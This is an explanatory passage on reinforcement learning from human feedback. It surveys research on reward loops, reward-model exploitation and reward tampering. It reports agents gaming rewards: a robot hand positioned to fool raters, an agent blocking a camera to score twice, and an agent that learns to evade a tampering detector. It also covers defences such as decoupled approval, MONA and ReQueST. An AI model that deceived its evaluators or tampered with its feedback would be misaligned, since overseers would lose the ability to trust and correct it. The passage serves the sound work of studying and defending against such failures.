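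These people had taught a short-sighted program and might have taught a far-sighted one differently. In a second experiment, 42 people taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each person's robot used one of five discount factors (γ) from the start, and training stopped after five arrivals or 300 moves. Success became rarer as γ rose. With only seven to ten people per group, the difference between a γ of 0 and 0.7 could easily be chance, but the success rates at 0.9 and 1 were each statistically significantly lower than at 0.

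Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with a positive total. Half of the people who punished more than they praised still created such a loop. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the water received more praise relative to punishment than the robots that did. One teacher noticed that their robot, which used a discount factor of 0.9, hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

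### The price of looking only one step ahead

Setting γ to zero, as TAMER does, removes the incentive to go in circles. But as Knox and colleagues point out, the teacher then has to communicate the right behaviour in every situation, such as going left at a certain corner. With a far-sighted program, she could approve only of reaching the goal, and the program might find a better route than the one she had in mind.

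Knox and Stone later tried to remove the loops while keeping the far-sighted program. Reaching the water no longer ended the reward, because the robot went straight back to the start and continued to collect it. If the robot in the three-step example also returns to the start, walking to the goal repeatedly earns +1 on every step. With γ at 0.9, that is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10, compared with 3.61 for pacing just short of the goal.

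In an experiment with 107 people, this change largely worked. Success was about equally common at every discount factor below 1. The far-sighted robots also learned more about the goal. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots with a γ of 0.99 found another way to the water. Only two of the successful robots with other discount factors did, one at 0.9 and one at 1.

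However, the program could recalculate the value of all 30 squares about forty times per move, which would be impossible in a large world. Knox and Stone therefore tested a program that mainly updated squares near the robot. Robots using it took an average of 272 moves to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for robots using the original program. They probably took longer because every square started with a value of zero, so a generous teacher soon made the squares around the robot look better than the unexplored ones, and the robot stayed where it had already received praise.

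A programmer could instead make every reward negative, so that the robot hurries to finish, but this assumes that every way of finishing is a success. Knox and Stone also built a version of the maze with a pit closer to the start than the water was. In that maze, a robot that received only punishment would do best to head for the pit. For the trials in which reaching either the pit or the water ended the episode, the researchers counted how many robots reached the water at least ten times during training. The share was larger among robots with cruder planning than among those that planned almost perfectly, so a better optimiser can produce worse behaviour when the reward is wrong. The cruder program was probably worse at finding the loops.

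### Rewarding only changes in a score

The same problem arises when programmers add rewards by hand to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a program from 1998 that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

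Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The programmer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back down. Over a trajectory that starts in s₀, the discounted bonuses are

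[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, as do the corresponding terms in every later pair of brackets. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate states cancel out of the total. If γ is 1 and the agent returns to where it began, the total is zero. If γ is below 1 and the agent continues forever, γᵀ shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), whether the agent goes in circles or stands still.

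In the three-step example, let the potential be 0 at the start and 1 after one step forward. With γ at 0.9, stepping forward gives 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Stepping back gives −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. The two cancel, so the lap is now worth 0 instead of 0.55.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding such bonuses to any reward function leaves its best policies unchanged. Klassen's derivation shows why: the bonuses lower the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. The proof needs care at the end of an episode, where nothing cancels the last potential, so programmers usually set it to zero. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy look best, unless the programmer knows more about the environment.

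### When the reward is a change in learned utility

The Playhouse agent's reward has almost the same form. It is the change in a learned utility from one moment to the next. Without discounting, the rewards again add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. If picking up a toy duck raises the utility from 0.2 to 1.2 and putting the duck down returns the utility to 0.2, doing this a hundred times gives a total reward of zero.

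But in shaping, the bonuses are added to a reward that is already correct, and by the theorem they do it no harm. With a learned utility, there is no correct reward to add to. The agent only tries to reach situations with high utility, so its behaviour can be no better than the utility function.

This reward also lacks the γ in front of the new state's score. If the agent discounts later rewards with a γ of 0.9, picking up the duck and putting it down earns 1 − 0.9, or 0.1, and repeating this for ever earns 0.53. Picking up the duck and holding on to it earns 1, so the loop is not the best policy. With the γ added, the loop would earn nothing, but over a long enough episode every behaviour would return about the same amount, the negative of the initial utility, and the agent would have nothing to learn from.

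The cancellation also depends on the utility returning to its old value when the scene does. A network that takes in the whole episode so far may assign the same scene a different utility the second time. Suppose that after the agent has picked up the duck and put it back, the utility is 0.5 instead of 0.2, because the earlier pick-up still raises the network's output. The agent has then earned 0.3, and may earn more by doing the same again. The total can't exceed the difference between the initial utility and the highest one the network can produce, but the agent can profit from repetition until it reaches that limit.

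Even a utility without this flaw may be highest in the wrong situation. Suppose the setter wanted the duck on the bedroom shelf, but the utility is higher when the duck is on the kitchen shelf. The agent will then take the duck straight to the kitchen.

### Mistakes that training seeks out

A reward model might overrate some behaviours and underrate others by the same amount, so that its errors average out over a set of recordings. The errors stop averaging out when an agent is trained to maximise the model's reward, because the agent does more of what the model overrates and less of what it underrates, until the model overrates much of what the agent does.

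When OpenAI announced the method of learning from pairs of clips in 2017, it showed a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand had learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding it. This fooled the people comparing the clips, so the reward model matched their judgments but rewarded the wrong behaviour. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

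In another case the teacher made no mistakes, because it was a program that compared clips using the game's real score. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on reward models fitted only to comparisons of clips from the beginning of training. In the table-tennis video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The early clips showed only how a beginner plays. As the agent improved, it reached situations that those clips didn't cover, and there the reward model captured only part of what the score rewarded.

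Fresh feedback helps with the Pong problem because it comes from what the agent is doing now. Once the agent starts playing endless rallies, they appear in the clips the teacher compares. The teacher prefers clips in which the agent wins a point, so the updated reward model gives the rallies less reward. The agent may then find another mistake in the model, which would take more comparisons to correct.

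People would have kept approving of the grasping hand if they had made more comparisons from the same angle. They needed a better view. New feedback also can't correct a model whose input leaves out the relevant difference. If the model receives only images from one camera, and two situations look identical in them, it has to give both the same score, even if the teacher was in the room and could tell them apart. Feedback on a physical robot may also arrive after the robot has broken something.

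### Reward models without a teacher on hand

Many robotics researchers now use general-purpose models to judge a robot's success from a video and a written instruction. Unless the researchers arrange for someone to review the robot's new behaviour during training, a mistake in the model can persist until training ends.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used an off-the-shelf vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to label each attempt by a simulated arm as a success or failure once the attempt ended. On a task called Assemble-Nut, the reward rose during training even though the arm never completed the task. The model tended to label attempts successful too early, for example when the arm had only picked the object up.

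Gumbsch and colleagues reduced such errors by rewording the instruction. They cut three demonstrations of each simulated task into clips, some ending before the task was complete and some after. A second model then proposed new wordings over a hundred rounds, and the software kept each one that improved the judgements. It gave a hundred times more weight to correctly rejecting unfinished attempts than to recognising finished ones, because a false success gives the policy the wrong goal, while a missed success slows learning.

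When the task was to pick up a can and put it in its place, the share of unfinished clips that the model accepted fell from 26.1% to zero with the new wording, but the share of finished clips that it recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. The researchers chose the wording using these same clips, so the figures probably overstate its benefit. Policies trained with the new wordings also succeeded more often, which is better evidence. On a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original wording, and similar to the rate with a hand-written check.

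Some of the new wordings no longer described the scene accurately. One called a blue stick red, apparently because that matched what the model detected in the image. This wording worked better as a reward, but it would mislead a person who read it to find out what the robot was meant to do.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

Counting real successes would have revealed the problem in the Assemble-Nut case, but not in a case that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *CriticHack*. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before the training they studied, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and instead opened the upper drawer further in 14.1%. They then trained copies of the robot's policy on different rewards, including two general-purpose reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, and the simulator's measure of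 task completion.

| Reward used in training | Change in successes (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with either reward model made the robot better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. The same happened on a physical robot, without further training. In 120 trials per reward, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the original policy and 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's measure.

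Robometer would have passed an ordinary accuracy test even though it could barely distinguish successes from attempts on the wrong drawer. When Luo and colleagues compared a random success with a random failure from the original policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. Most of the failures were easy to score low because the robot had achieved very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the success scored higher only 54% of the time. Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all attempts.

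Training moves a policy away from low-scoring attempts and towards anything that scores well above them. Luo and colleagues describe this with a standard formula for a policy that seeks reward but pays a penalty for straying from its starting point:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the attempt's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. To see the effect, suppose that every attempt earns the average score for its type. The remaining failures, 68.7% of attempts, must then score about 0.18. With β at 0.5, the formula raises successes from 17% to 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong drawers become more common even though they score slightly lower than successes, because nearly everything else scores lower still.

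If attempts that use the wrong drawer score highest, strong enough optimisation will eventually replace successful attempts with these. Luo and colleagues saw the success rate fall in this way in two runs with a more restricted training method.

The formula uses only the policy's attempts before training, so the researchers could use it to predict the effects of training. In another task, the robot had to stack a red cube while a second cube served as a decoy. They predicted that training on Robometer would make the robot stack the decoy more often in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two they fell to zero.

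Robometer recognised the opening of a drawer but did not distinguish the drawer named in the instruction from the others. When the researchers changed the instruction to ask for the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot does the right thing to the wrong object, because randomly swapping instructions seldom produces such near misses.

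They also found a fix that needs no new human judgements. After each simulated attempt, the software moves every object that the instruction doesn't mention back to where it started, renders the images again and has Robometer score those. A robot that opened the upper drawer then gets no credit for it, because that drawer hasn't moved in the new images. Policies trained this way succeeded 14.1 percentage points more often and opened the wrong drawer only 1.9 points more often. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved didn't work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

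This repair is possible only if the robot is trained in a simulator, and only after someone has identified the type of mistake. For example, resetting the other drawers would not discourage a robot from opening the middle drawer hard enough to damage it.

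## What if the agent can interfere with the feedback?

When a teacher's avatar shares a room with the agent, the agent can affect both her and whatever carries her feedback, such as a button, a camera or a chat window. If the training program counts presses of a praise button as reward, an agent that knocks a cup against the button gets the same reward as one that is praised for putting the cup on the table, and the knock may be easier to learn.

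Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the user has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the learning program receives. An agent tampers when it inappropriately influences the process that should connect the two. Feedback tampering means changing the teacher's feedback or the way the feedback updates the reward. An agent can also exploit its reward without tampering, when the process works as designed but gives the wrong behaviour a high score. The arm that endlessly tapped the cup on the table was exploiting its reward, because the teacher did praise each touch. It would have been tampering if it had pressed the praise button itself.

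The distinction matters because more feedback can correct a reward model that overrates some behaviour, but it doesn't help if the agent controls how the feedback arrives. Some cases are hard to classify, such as OpenAI's robot hand, which hovered between the camera and the ball. The raters could still answer sincerely, but the hand changed what they could see. Everitt and colleagues treat influence over the information behind a reward as a separate kind of tampering, so the classification depends on whether the camera's view is part of the feedback process or part of the task.

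An agent can also tamper by avoiding its teacher. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The user wants only diamonds in the goal area, but the program starts out rewarding rocks and corrects this only when the agent passes the user's square. An agent that walks around the user, so that the program keeps rewarding rocks, has tampered with its reward. The agent can also change the reward settings directly. Two other squares hold the settings for rocks and diamonds, and stepping on one switches its setting between −1 and +1. The agent gets the most observed reward by setting both to +1 and collecting everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 1, or 0.

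### A reward made of two blocks

In most simulators, an agent can't tamper with its reward because its actions can't affect how the reward is delivered. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a 3D world without this protection. The agent collects apples and receives feedback as the distance between two blocks, which it can push, carry and throw.

At every step, the software records the current feedback by placing the "offset" block at a set distance from the "base" block's original position. The agent's program then reads the actual distance between the blocks. Suppose the base block starts at 0 and the reward is 1, so the software puts the offset block at 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 5, the program reads 5 once, and the software puts the block back on the next step. If the agent drags the base block to −10, the program reads 11 when the reward is 1 and 10 when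 the reward is 0. The extra 10 remains until the episode ends, because the software still measures from the base block's original position.

The blocks represent a teacher. Moving the offset block is like provoking a single insincere "good", and moving the base block is like making the teacher more generous from then on. Kumar and colleagues assume the feedback was accurate before the agent interfered with it, so that any failure comes from tampering rather than a badly chosen reward.

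In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested agents on a task where small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple, behind a door, is worth 10. Standing on a sensor opens the door. Eating the large apple ends the episode, so a good agent eats the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the program read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

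A standard reinforcement learning agent went straight to the blocks, carried them to new positions and ignored the apples. It tampered in roughly 78% of episodes, though this rate varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs. It earned an average of 1.0 points, compared with 14.8 for an agent that received the true reward directly. That agent still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by bumping into them.

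The researchers then trained a neural network to detect the tampering. They subtracted a penalty from the reward when the network's output suggested tampering, and ended the episode if it put the probability above 50%. The detector caught every episode in which a standard agent it hadn't been trained on tampered. But a learned detector, like a reward model, makes errors that an agent can learn to exploit. An agent trained against this detector learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector.

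These figures don't show how often agents would tamper elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, because agents that rarely came across the blocks never discovered what moving them did. A household robot that talks to its teacher all day would not have this difficulty. Kumar and colleagues recommend REALab as a test that is informative mainly when an agent fails it, since there are many more ways to tamper in the real world than by moving two blocks.

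Two recent experiments in small grid worlds, neither with a human teacher, produced similar failures. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), which studies rewards for keeping an internal need satisfied, all 20 agents in one comparison learned the task when they couldn't tamper with the signal, but only one of 20 did when they could. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), the number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 to 4 out of 20 when the researchers added a free action that reset the reward mechanism.

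### Less foresight, less tampering

The standard agent walked to the blocks because it expected more reward after it got there. An agent with a discount factor of zero has no reason to make the trip. Like TAMER, it relies on the teacher to judge where each action leads and picks the action with the highest approval.

Uesato and colleagues gave such an agent approval through the same blocks, using a neural network instead of a person. The network had learned the task from true rewards, and it scored each action by how much better it was than the average action. The agent collected apples as intended until its route took it past a block. It then picked up the block, because that raised the feedback immediately, and went back to the apples. The version based on Q-learning tampered in 26% of episodes, and the version that adjusts its policy directly, as COACH does, tampered in 18%.

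Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed this combination of a short-sighted agent and a far-sighted judge further in *MONA*. In one test, a camera checked the agent's work in a grid world. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera so it could score twice. The short-sighted agent scored once, as intended, because blocking the camera earned no immediate reward. The paper also proves that such an agent has no incentive to influence later rewards. However, it still has an incentive to mislead the judge about its current action.

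The approval also mustn't depend on what happened after the action. If the judge waits for the outcome, the agent can again be rewarded for a plan that she wouldn't have approved in advance. This is awkward for live teaching, where people press the button after seeing what the agent did. Another drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the judge doesn't understand.

### Judging an action that the agent may not have taken

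Short-sightedness leaves one problem, which is that an action can corrupt its own score. When the agent picks up a block, the inflated feedback arrives as the verdict on picking up the block. Uesato and colleagues' solution, decoupled approval, separates the action that the agent takes from the action that the teacher judges. Each step works as follows:

1. In state s, the program draws an action a from its policy, and the agent performs it.
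2. The program makes a second, independent draw from the same policy. This gives a query action k, which may or may not be the same as a.
3. The teacher judges how good k would be in state s.
4. The program receives her approval, d, which action a may have corrupted.
5. The program uses d to adjust the probability of k.

The update is

θ ← θ + α d ∇π(s, k) / π(s, k)

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and α for the learning rate. This is the COACH update, except that it changes the probability of the action the teacher judged instead of the one the agent performed.

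Suppose the agent can either eat an apple, which deserves an approval of 1, or drag a block, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives on that step. If it does each half the time, four combinations are equally likely:

| Action taken | Action judged | True approval | Approval received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | Eat | 1 | 1 |
| Eat | Drag | 0 | 0 |
| Drag | Eat | 1 | 11 |
| Drag | Drag | 0 | 10 |

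An agent that gets feedback only on the actions it takes sees just the first and last rows, where eating gets 1 and dragging gets 10, so it learns to drag. In decoupled approval, eating receives an average of (1 + 11) / 2 = 6 and dragging receives (0 + 10) / 2 = 5. Dragging the block raises both averages equally, so eating still scores 1 higher, which is the difference between the true approvals.

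The same cancellation proves the general case. Suppose the approval received is the true approval plus a corruption c. The average update then has one part from the true approval and one from c. Since c depends on the action taken and not on the query, the second part is the average of c multiplied by the average of ∇π/π. The average of ∇π/π is always zero, because a policy's probabilities add up to 1 and any change that raises some of them must lower others. The average update is therefore the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval.

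The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the teacher is judging. If the agent jams the blocks so that every reading is 10, nothing can be learned from the feedback. Uesato and colleagues also describe "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise their own approval. For example, an agent might persuade its teacher that persuasion is helpful. The teacher would then praise persuasion even when the program asked about it separately. They consider the proof's assumption too strong for many real settings, and it seems likely to fail with human teachers.

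The proof also assumes that the teacher judges actions accurately, including ones she never sees. She might have to say how good turning left would be while she watches the agent turn right. People may find this harder than reacting to what happened, and nobody in the study had to do it.

The Q-learning version needs a further correction. When its estimates favour dragging, the program usually both drags and asks about dragging, so over many steps the inflated feedback goes mostly to dragging. To compensate, the program makes bigger updates for queries it was less likely to choose. Uesato and colleagues ran the two-action example 100 times. The estimates favoured the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs with the correction, but in only 15 without it, even though the program still drew the action to perform and the action to ask about separately at every step.

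In the apple task, the agents compared as follows:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, delivered directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of own actions, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of own actions, policy update | 18% | 13.4 |
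| Decoupled approval, policy update | 6% | 13.7 |

Making the agent short-sighted recovered most of the lost points. Decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent with nothing to gain from tampering, but the 0.3 points it added are within the variation between runs. In a second task, where agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, decoupling had no clear benefit. Every agent that learned from approval tampered in 3% of episodes or fewer, probably because the researchers had trained the approving network to avoid tampering itself. Decoupling matters most when the judge overlooks tampering and the blocks are in the agent's path.

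The agents also trained for about 100 million steps, with a verdict available at every step. A person couldn't give that many verdicts, so a real system would need a model of the teacher's approval, and that model would have its own errors.

### Choosing whom to ask

Besides interfering with feedback physically, an agent that knows it will learn its reward from a teacher can steer what it learns by choosing when, whom or whether to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward while acting on it.

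In their example, a child will adopt whatever career the first parent she asks recommends. Becoming a banker is easy and brings a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor is hard and brings 1. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor", she gets the higher reward by asking her mother, and so chooses her own goal while appearing to learn it.

In general, let h be everything that the agent has done and observed by the end of an episode. A learning process gives a probability P(R | h) to each possible reward function R. An agent that maximises the reward it will end up with chooses the policy π that maximises

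Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R(h), summed over all h and R

The agent's policy can raise this total by doing better under a given standard R, which is all the teacher wanted, or by making an easier R more probable.

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that limit the second. A process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the reward function it learns on average. The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that facts outside the agent's control fix the right reward and the agent's experience serves only as evidence about them. With the two parents, which condition holds depends on what they would say:

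| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent changes | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | The career | Riggable |
| Each either answer, with equal odds and independently | The career, but only when they disagree, and the odds stay even | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The same answer as each other, with equal odds | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |

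The weaker condition, unriggability, isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The swap doesn't change the odds that White or Black is the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then plays to lose.

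The researchers trained such agents with Q-learning on a small grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent walked to the mother, heard an answer it could already predict, and went back for the money. Its total reward was 9.5, but going straight to the money would have given it 9.9. The detour was wasteful by either standard, and Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to such waste if one relabels its reward functions.

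When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent asked neither of them. Because it hadn't asked, its reward was an even mixture of the two careers' rewards, and it scored 4.9 on that mixture by taking the money. If it had asked, it would have been left with the doctor's reward and scored less than 1. By the correct standard, its behaviour scored −0.1. Like the agent that walked around the user in the rocks-and-diamonds world, it did better by its own measure because nobody corrected it.

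To remedy this, Armstrong and colleagues have the agent maximise the reward it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. They compare this with an agent told to maximise whatever an envelope contains in an hour. That agent can put its own instruction inside. If it must instead maximise what the envelope would have contained if the agent had never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing a new instruction. In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so what she would say determined the correct reward. The corrected agent took the stethoscope when both parents would say "doctor", and earned a reward of 0.9.

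This works only if the agent can predict what would have happened under the default policy, and only if the default gives a good answer. Armstrong and colleagues met the second condition by defining the mother as correct. The remedy also conflicts with continued teaching, because teachers use fresh feedback to correct a reward model as the agent's behaviour changes, and Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can change while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent may ignore a genuine correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. For example, the robot might ignore a teacher's complaint about a new way it has just found to break cups.

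The agent could instead treat feedback as evidence about a fixed intention. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent would visit the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect. But a programmer has to specify how the user's intention leads to her feedback, including how tampering would distort it. The agent can't learn this relationship from data because it never observes the intention. An agent that values information may also seek it in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating its teacher.

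The teacher may not have a fixed intention. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose reward functions can change over time, partly because of what the AI does. If a robot's convenience gradually leads its owner to stop caring how tidy the kitchen is, there are at least two standards for judging the robot, and no amount of honest feedback can determine which should count.

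Most of the agents described earlier had little opportunity to influence their teachers' judgements. The Playhouse raters judged recordings afterwards, and the agent then practised on a reward model that stayed fixed during training. But Kumar and colleagues point out that agents regain this opportunity whenever a system alternates between acting, collecting feedback and learning. An agent could then learn a behaviour in one round because of its effect on the judgements in the next.

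### Judging behaviour that hasn't happened

ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) uses a learned simulator so that people can judge dangerous behaviour without any agent carrying it out. A person first explores the world safely, and a neural network learns from the recordings to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions. ReQueST then makes videos of simulated behaviour, and people's judgements of these videos are used to train a reward model before the agent acts.

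An earlier version of the method worked in simple 2D worlds with a program as the teacher. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, tested the method with human teachers in a 3D arena. The arena had two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opened when the agent stepped on a button. One version of the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. The other had two REALab blocks, and any contact with them counted as unsafe. The arena was a computer simulation, but the researchers treated it as the real world, where accidents would matter.

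Twenty contractors explored for eight hours each and recorded about 15,000 trajectories. The researchers asked them to cover as much of the arena as they could, rather than eat as many apples as possible, so that the network would learn what happened everywhere in it. This stage is expensive, and it works only for tasks that many people can do safely. Rahtz and colleagues give helicopter flight as an example of a task that few people could do safely.

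The judgements took another 10 person-hours. Each was a reward sketch, a curve that a contractor drew with the mouse beneath a clip of 50 frames to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. Contractors were instructed to draw the curve at 0 when no apple was visible, higher as the agent approached one, and at the lowest value as soon as it came too close to the edge or a block. Each sketch took about 90 seconds. The first 500 sketches were for clips of random behaviour and took eight hours.

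For the remaining 200 sketches, the program searched for imagined behaviour that the reward model scored especially high or low. If the model gave bad behaviour a high score, the contractor could correct the mistake before any agent exploited it. These sketches took two hours.

When the agent finally acted, it used both networks to plan. It simulated 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each, chose the one with the highest predicted return, carried out the first 50 steps and planned again.

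### Why the agent needed a reason to eat

The sketches were flawed as a reward because they were highest when the agent stood right next to an apple and fell to 0 when the apple disappeared. Eating the apple would end the reward, so the best policy was to walk up to an apple and stay there. With the planner's discount factor of 0.99, standing beside an apple for 100 steps at the maximum sketch value of 1 gives a discounted return of about 63.

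If the agent had been rewarded only for changes in the sketch's value, as the Playhouse agent was for changes in utility, it would have received no reward for standing still. But the value falls from nearly 1 to 0 when the agent eats the apple, so the agent would have been penalized for succeeding.

Rahtz and colleagues instead wrote a bonus by hand. The agent earned an extra 100 whenever the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when a nearby apple disappears. The bonus was larger than the 63 for standing still, so eating a nearby apple became worthwhile.

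The agent sometimes found another way to earn the bonus. It walked up to an apple and turned away, so that the apple left its view and the predicted reward dropped. Then it looked back and repeated this. The reward model received one frame at a time, so it couldn't distinguish an apple the agent had eaten from one behind the agent. This was reward exploitation rather than tampering, because the bonus worked as the researchers had written it.

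They also tried simpler feedback, in which people labelled moments as good (eating an apple), unsafe or neutral. This avoided the problem with distance, but the agent barely managed one apple per episode. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating, too few for the model to learn to recognise success.

### What ReQueST achieved

In the arena without walls, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes. A standard reinforcement learning agent that received the true rewards ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times while learning.

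Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of which happened while contractors were exploring. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure without the recordings that contained falls, the finished agent was about as safe as before. It had learned to avoid falls without seeing any, because people had given lower ratings to imagined positions near the edge. More careful explorers might therefore reduce accidents in training almost to zero.

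In the arena with blocks, the distance between the blocks determined the standard agent's reward, so it pushed them as far apart as it could and hardly ate any apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. It touched blocks more often than its counterpart in the arena with an edge fell off, particularly in the smallest arena, where blocks were hard to avoid.

This is good evidence that people can teach an agent to leave a feedback device alone. It is weaker evidence about an agent that could gain from tampering. The ReQueST agent's reward came from its own networks, not from the blocks, so moving the blocks would have earned it nothing even without the low sketches. The result might have been different if the contractors' sketches had also reached the program through something the agent could move.

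The quality of the imagined videos limited both the teaching and the planning. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. More sketches would probably not have helped much, since performance levelled off after about 250. Rahtz and colleagues also found no reliable way to tell from the networks alone which reward model would work best, so they chose its settings by running agents in the arena itself. With a physical robot, that would bring back some of the risk the method is supposed to avoid.

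Danger is easiest to judge in advance when there is a warning, such as an edge coming closer. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe moment can turn into an accident with almost no warning. They suggest letting a robot use plastic cups first to learn about falling.

### When the teacher can't see what is wrong

Decoupled approval and ReQueST both depend on a teacher who recognises bad behaviour when she judges it. With decoupled approval, she doesn't have to notice when an action tampers with the feedback, because the false praise cancels out. But if she sincerely approves of a harmful action, the agent learns to take it. ReQueST requires her to recognise danger in a blurred video that shows only part of the scene. Rahtz and colleagues think this requirement is reasonable for present tasks but warn that future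 systems may find ways to tamper that people can't recognise.

Even the red blocks didn't look dangerous. The contractors marked down every approach to them because their instructions said to. Without those instructions, a contractor who saw a robot bump into a red block on its way to an apple might well have drawn a rising curve.

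## How much of the teacher's intention can feedback reveal?

The program may learn the wrong reward even if nobody tampers with the feedback and it fits every answer perfectly, because several reward functions can fit the same answers. The program also has to assume something about how the teacher arrives at her answers, and that assumption may be false.

### When every cup is blue

Suppose a teacher wants cups on the table, and every cup in the simulated kitchen is blue. She compares clips where a blue cup ends up on the table with clips where it ends up on the floor, and she prefers the table. A reward function that gives 1 for a cup on the table fits her choices, but so does one that gives 1 for any blue object on the table. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which turns differences in reward into probabilities of choice, both functions give each of her answers a probability of 73%. If the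 two functions start out equally likely, they therefore remain so even after ten thousand of these answers.

It would be better to show her a red cup on the table in one clip and a blue book on the table in the other. The first function predicts a 73% chance that she picks the red cup, and the second predicts 27%. If she picks the red cup, the odds in favour of the first function rise to 2.7 to 1, and three such answers raise them to 20 to 1. Comparing a red cup on the table with a red cup on the floor would help less. The second function gives both clips zero reward, so it predicts a 50% chance for each, and choosing the cup on the table raises the odds to only about 1.5 to 1.

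A programmer can easily recolour a cup in a simulator, but it is harder to realise that colour might matter, when the camera angle or the pattern on the tablecloth might matter too. Christiano and colleagues' method, which asks the teacher about clips on which several networks disagree, may not raise the question of colour. The clips come from the agent's own practice, which contains no red cups, and networks that have seen only blue cups may all have learned to rely on blue and so agree.

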